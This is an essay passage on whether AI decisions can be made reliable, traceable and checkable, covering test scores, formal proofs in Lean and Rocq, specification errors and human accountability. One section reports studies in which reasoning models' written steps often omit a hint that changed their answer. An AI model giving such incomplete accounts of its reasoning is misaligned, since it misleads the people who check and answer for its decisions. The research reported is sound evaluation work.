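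These scores suggest that the model is at least as reliable as human experts on this kind of problem, but no test score can guarantee reliability. A model that made one error on a test of 50 problems could still have a true error rate of up to about 11%, and a model that made none could have one of up to about 7%.

A model with a high average score can also be inconsistent. Toloka, a company that sells data and testing to AI developers, ran each of its simulated business tasks five times and counted a task as reliably solved only if the model succeeded every time. Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's leading model when Toloka tested it, reliably solved 57.8% of the tasks, and the next best model 50.1%. Fable 5 may still succeed on most individual runs, since a model with a 90% chance of success on every run would succeed all five times on only about 59% of tasks. But a business that handles the same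 request every day needs the stricter measure, and Ferrucci was right to treat consistency as a separate requirement.

The models have more trouble with open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded them on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research, and the top two models averaged 65%. In a second round that November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. These results are a good reason to supervise an LLM, but they give little support to Ferrucci's remedy, because nobody can write down the rules for a good research plan and give them to a reasoning engine.

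Where the rules do exist, a system can guarantee that its answers follow them even if its model is right only on average. Corrêa and colleagues discarded every plan that failed their checking program. Someone using that combination might get no plan, but would never get one that broke the stated rules. The LLM solves the problem and conventional software checks the answer, whereas the LLM Sandwich divides the work differently. The software company SAP told Meyer about a related method for writing code in SAP's own programming language. It said that further training got an LLM to about 80% accuracy, and that adding a program to reject each illegal word-piece as the model produced it raised accuracy to 99.8%.

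Such a checker can confirm that a nurse rota obeys the rules. The manager needs a solver, or a proof that a program can check, to show that no better rota exists or that no rota can satisfy all the rules.

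## Whether an AI's decision can be traced, checked and justified

If a company's AI system refuses an employee's request for family leave, she will want to know why, whether the refusal follows from the company's policy, and who can overturn it if it doesn't. Hearing that the system is right 99% of the time won't satisfy her, and even a system that was right about every employee could leave these questions unanswered.

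Ferrucci tends to ask for three things together: an explanation, a check, and someone who can answer for the decision. An explanation is faithful if it states what produced the answer. A check shows whether the answer follows from the rules, regardless of how the system reached it. For example, a manager can check a refusal against the policy without knowing what produced it, and a chatbot can give a reason that would justify the refusal but played no part in it.

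A reasoning engine can list the rules that led to its answer, which explains the answer and lets people check it. The engine cannot be held responsible for the decision, but the people who chose the rules and entered the facts about the employee remain responsible for both.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) set nearly the same standard. Doug Lenat spent decades building Cyc, a system that reasons from a huge stock of hand-written knowledge. He and Marcus want a user to be able to keep asking "Why is that?" until the AI reaches basic facts, with a known source for everything it relies on. They admit that people seldom demand this of each other, but think it is normal in science and in important decisions about health or money.

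### Whether a model's written steps explain its answer

A reasoning model writes out its steps before it answers, which looks like the trace Ferrucci wants. Researchers usually test whether those steps are faithful by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that favors one option, such as a remark that a professor would choose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, so a faithful account should mention it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes this method and uses a second LLM to judge whether the steps acknowledge the hint.

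Chen and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, and the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 acknowledged the hint in 39% of cases, according to *Lie to Me* (2026). *Lie to Me* ran its own version and found a faithfulness rate of 69.7% with a Claude model as the judge and 82.6% with a combination of text matching and another model. On hints that encouraged the model to agree with somebody's opinion, the two judges differed by 43 percentage points. The questions and hints also differed from those used in 2025, so the higher rates don't establish that models have become more honest about their reasoning.

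Even at 82.6%, the steps did not mention the hint in about one in six of the cases where it apparently changed the answer. *Lie to Me* also found that models acknowledged hints more often in their intermediate reasoning than in the final answer, so someone who reads only the answer is less likely to learn about the hint.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* replies that written steps can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The distinction is reasonable, since an account can be incomplete without being false, although the paper tested only fairly small models. But if the employee's surname influenced the model's decision, an explanation that quotes only the leave policy will still mislead her, even if every sentence in it is accurate.

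The paper also used fairly easy questions, which a model can often answer without writing anything down. On a problem that needs hundreds of exact steps, a model probably depends more on its written work, so the steps may be a better guide to how it got the answer. But nobody can yet rely on them as a record, and the evidence favors Ferrucci on this point.

### Checking the answer instead

Ferrucci's opponents can concede all this and reply that people don't need to know how an answer arose if they can check it. Kleppmann (2025) makes this argument about software in *Prediction*. An LLM may "hallucinate nonsense" while writing a proof that a program is correct, but the proof checker will reject an invalid proof and force the model to try again.

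Lean is a formal language for mathematical statements and proofs, with a checker, called the kernel, that tests each step of a proof against fixed rules. Lenat and Marcus give the example of a simple deduction that Andorra has borders because it is a country and countries have borders. A checker would confirm that the proof has both premises available and that the fact about Andorra fits the condition in the rule about countries. If the proof established only that Andorra is a principality, the checker would reject the step until another one showed that principalities are countries. The check is the same whether a mathematician or an LLM wrote the proof. Lean does let an author mark a gap with the word "sorry" or add new assumptions, so anyone who relies on a proof has to check for improper uses of either.

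Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude used Lean to write the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines. Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. Every step of Claude's proof is open to inspection, but no person will read 13 million lines, so a proof can be fully traceable yet explain little to people.

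The readable version may not help either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not correspond to the proof it published in prose. If they are right, the theorem still holds as long as the Lean version states it correctly, but someone who reads the prose is reading an argument that Lean never checked. A model's written steps raise much the same problem.

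Checkers can also have bugs. In July 2026 Lean accepted an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about sequences of whole numbers. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explained that the proof exploited a missing check in the kernel. An unrelated bug let it past a week-old version of an independent checker too. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after someone isolated the problem. Lean now ships with four additional kernels, and de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, recommends rechecking proofs with all of them. Claude wrote one of these kernels under heavy human supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. False proofs may still get through occasionally, but one that passes several separate checkers should be very rare.

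### The 123 software libraries

Anthropic and the company Theorem applied this approach to ordinary software in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of code that other programs reuse.

Developers already test these libraries by "fuzzing," which means running a program that feeds them huge numbers of odd inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing finds bugs but can't show that none remain. The two companies therefore turned existing fuzz tests into exact statements to prove. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the statement for each of 239 test programs was that it exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 megabytes.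 Claude wrote the proofs, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked them.

The work took a few weeks. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports a total of about 180 million lines of proof, or roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

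The guarantee for these libraries covers only programs that run as a single thread on one type of chip, with a fixed amount of memory and a simplified model of the Linux operating system. A library could satisfy its proof and still return wrong results, as long as it didn't crash.

This project offers support to both sides. Claude carried out the long chains of exact reasoning that Ferrucci would have left to a reasoning engine. But nobody had to take Claude's word for the results, because a formal system decided which proofs were valid, and Ferrucci says trust should come from such a system. A failed attempt wasted only computing time.

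The project also avoided the hardest part of Ferrucci's problem, because "the program does not crash" is a simple requirement and people had already written the tests behind it. Google DeepMind had more to specify when it proved security properties of the messaging app Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) report in *AlphaProof Code* 6.5 million lines of checked proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines describing the requirements and how the chip behaves. Someone still has to read that description, though not the proof itself.

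Amazon sells businesses a more modest version of the same division of labor. Cook (2025), in *Your AI strategy needs mathematical logic*, describes Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, which test an AI system's statements against rules the customer defines. If a chatbot told our employee that she qualified for leave, the check would determine whether that followed from the formal version of the policy. Such tools can return "I don't know" when they can't prove an answer valid, and can often identify rules that conflict.

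Amazon's approach is less demanding than the other proposals. Lenat and Marcus want the engine to deduce the answer itself and give the source of each piece of knowledge, and Ferrucci wants much the same for narrower problems. Amazon lets the LLM answer and then checks the answer, but doesn't show the customer how the LLM arrived at it. Cook, an Amazon vice president, gives no error rates.

### When the rules are wrong

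All of these systems guarantee only that an answer follows from the rules they were given. This limitation is the most serious objection to Ferrucci's remedy, because someone has to translate those rules from ordinary language, and a bad translation can pass every later check.

*Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the formal rule requires only that the result not be negative, the checker will certify a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for 5, 3 and 7 is 7.

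Smaller errors are harder to spot. In an example from *VERINA* (2025), an LLM wrote "less than" instead of "less than or equal to," which excluded valid inputs. The same kind of error in a leave policy could turn "at least 12 months of service" into "more than 12 months." The engine would then refuse every employee who applied with exactly 12 months of service and cite that rule as the reason.

Researchers have roughly measured how often LLMs get such translations wrong. Vempaty and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 write short programs with proofs, following a method from an earlier paper. On one standard set of tasks, the checker accepted 99.1% of the results, but only 1.9% of those had a proof tied to a separate description of the task. Nearly 95% did not state what the result should be at all, mostly because the method never asked for such a statement. This shows that a program can count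 as "verified" without stating what its result should be, but it doesn't mean that the model mistranslated 95% of the tasks.

Their own system required every proof to refer to a separate formal description. Even so, 11% of the verified programs on one set of tasks and 15% on another failed hidden tests. Bad descriptions probably account for many of these failures, but faulty tests or conversion errors could explain some. *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports a much better result on different problems, with Claude writing "arguably valid" formal descriptions 98.8% of the time. All of these were programming tasks with fairly clear instructions. A company's leave policy is likely to be vaguer, which would probably make the error rate higher.

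Specialists can make such mistakes too. In a dispute with the security firm Cryspen, Symbolic Software (2026) alleged that Cryspen's formal description of an encryption standard had computed a different function from the published standard since its first version in 2024. If so, even a complete proof would have shown only that the program matched an incorrect description.

The best reply is that people can read and correct written rules. Ferrucci could challenge his father's doctors because they told him the statistical rule behind their judgment. If they had offered only a confident opinion, he would have had less to argue with.

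Some tools make this reading easier. Ferrucci's design uses a restricted English for this purpose. The newsletter post *New open tool* describes claimcheck, a program in which an LLM translates a formal rule back into English without seeing the original requirement, then compares the two and flags differences. This should catch a "more than" that ought to be "at least," although the LLM can make mistakes in both directions. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that as proofs become easier to produce, writing the right requirements becomes the bottleneck. Their employer sells help with this, but the Signal project supports their argument, because people guided and approved the specifications while AI agents found the proofs by themselves.

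### Decisions that resist rules

Some decisions have no complete set of rules to translate. Cook thinks automated reasoning suits tax law, personnel policies and eligibility for family leave, but he would distrust a formal definition of a good poem or a proof that a home furnace will never break.

Diagnosis is difficult because the same symptoms can fit several diseases, and the next test may overturn the most likely diagnosis. Lenat and Marcus point out that most of what people know is true only by default, and that many practical questions have good arguments on more than one side. They concede that a logic expressive enough to capture anything people can say in English usually makes a reasoning engine far too slow, though they say Cyc has ways around this.

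A legal judgment may depend on whether somebody took reasonable care. A programmer can easily write the rule that a person who failed to take reasonable care is liable, but someone still has to decide whether a particular driver took reasonable care on a particular road. Once a judge has decided that, the engine that applies the rule has little left to do.

Even where experts can write medical rules, correct inferences from them may lead to dangerous conclusions. In *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) tested a small knowledge base about the safety of medicines, with 228 statements entered directly and 712 inferred from them. One inference was that beta-blockers are safe for people with asthma, but these drugs can narrow the airways. An LLM's general knowledge helped the system flag 92 such conflicts. This reverses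 the arrangement Ferrucci wants, in which logic protects people from an LLM's mistakes.

### Who answers for the decision

Companies often handle accountability by having a human approve the machine's decisions. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) argue in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* that the people who use an AI system must also be able to interpret it, question it and intervene, and that assigning blame to a person is not enough.

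By that standard, a manager who signs every refusal without seeing the facts or the rules is not accountable in any useful sense. If the system shows her that it refused an employee for having 11 months of service, she can check the start date and reverse the decision if the date is wrong. She can also ask the company to change the rule if she thinks it is unfair. But the company has to give her the time and authority to do this.
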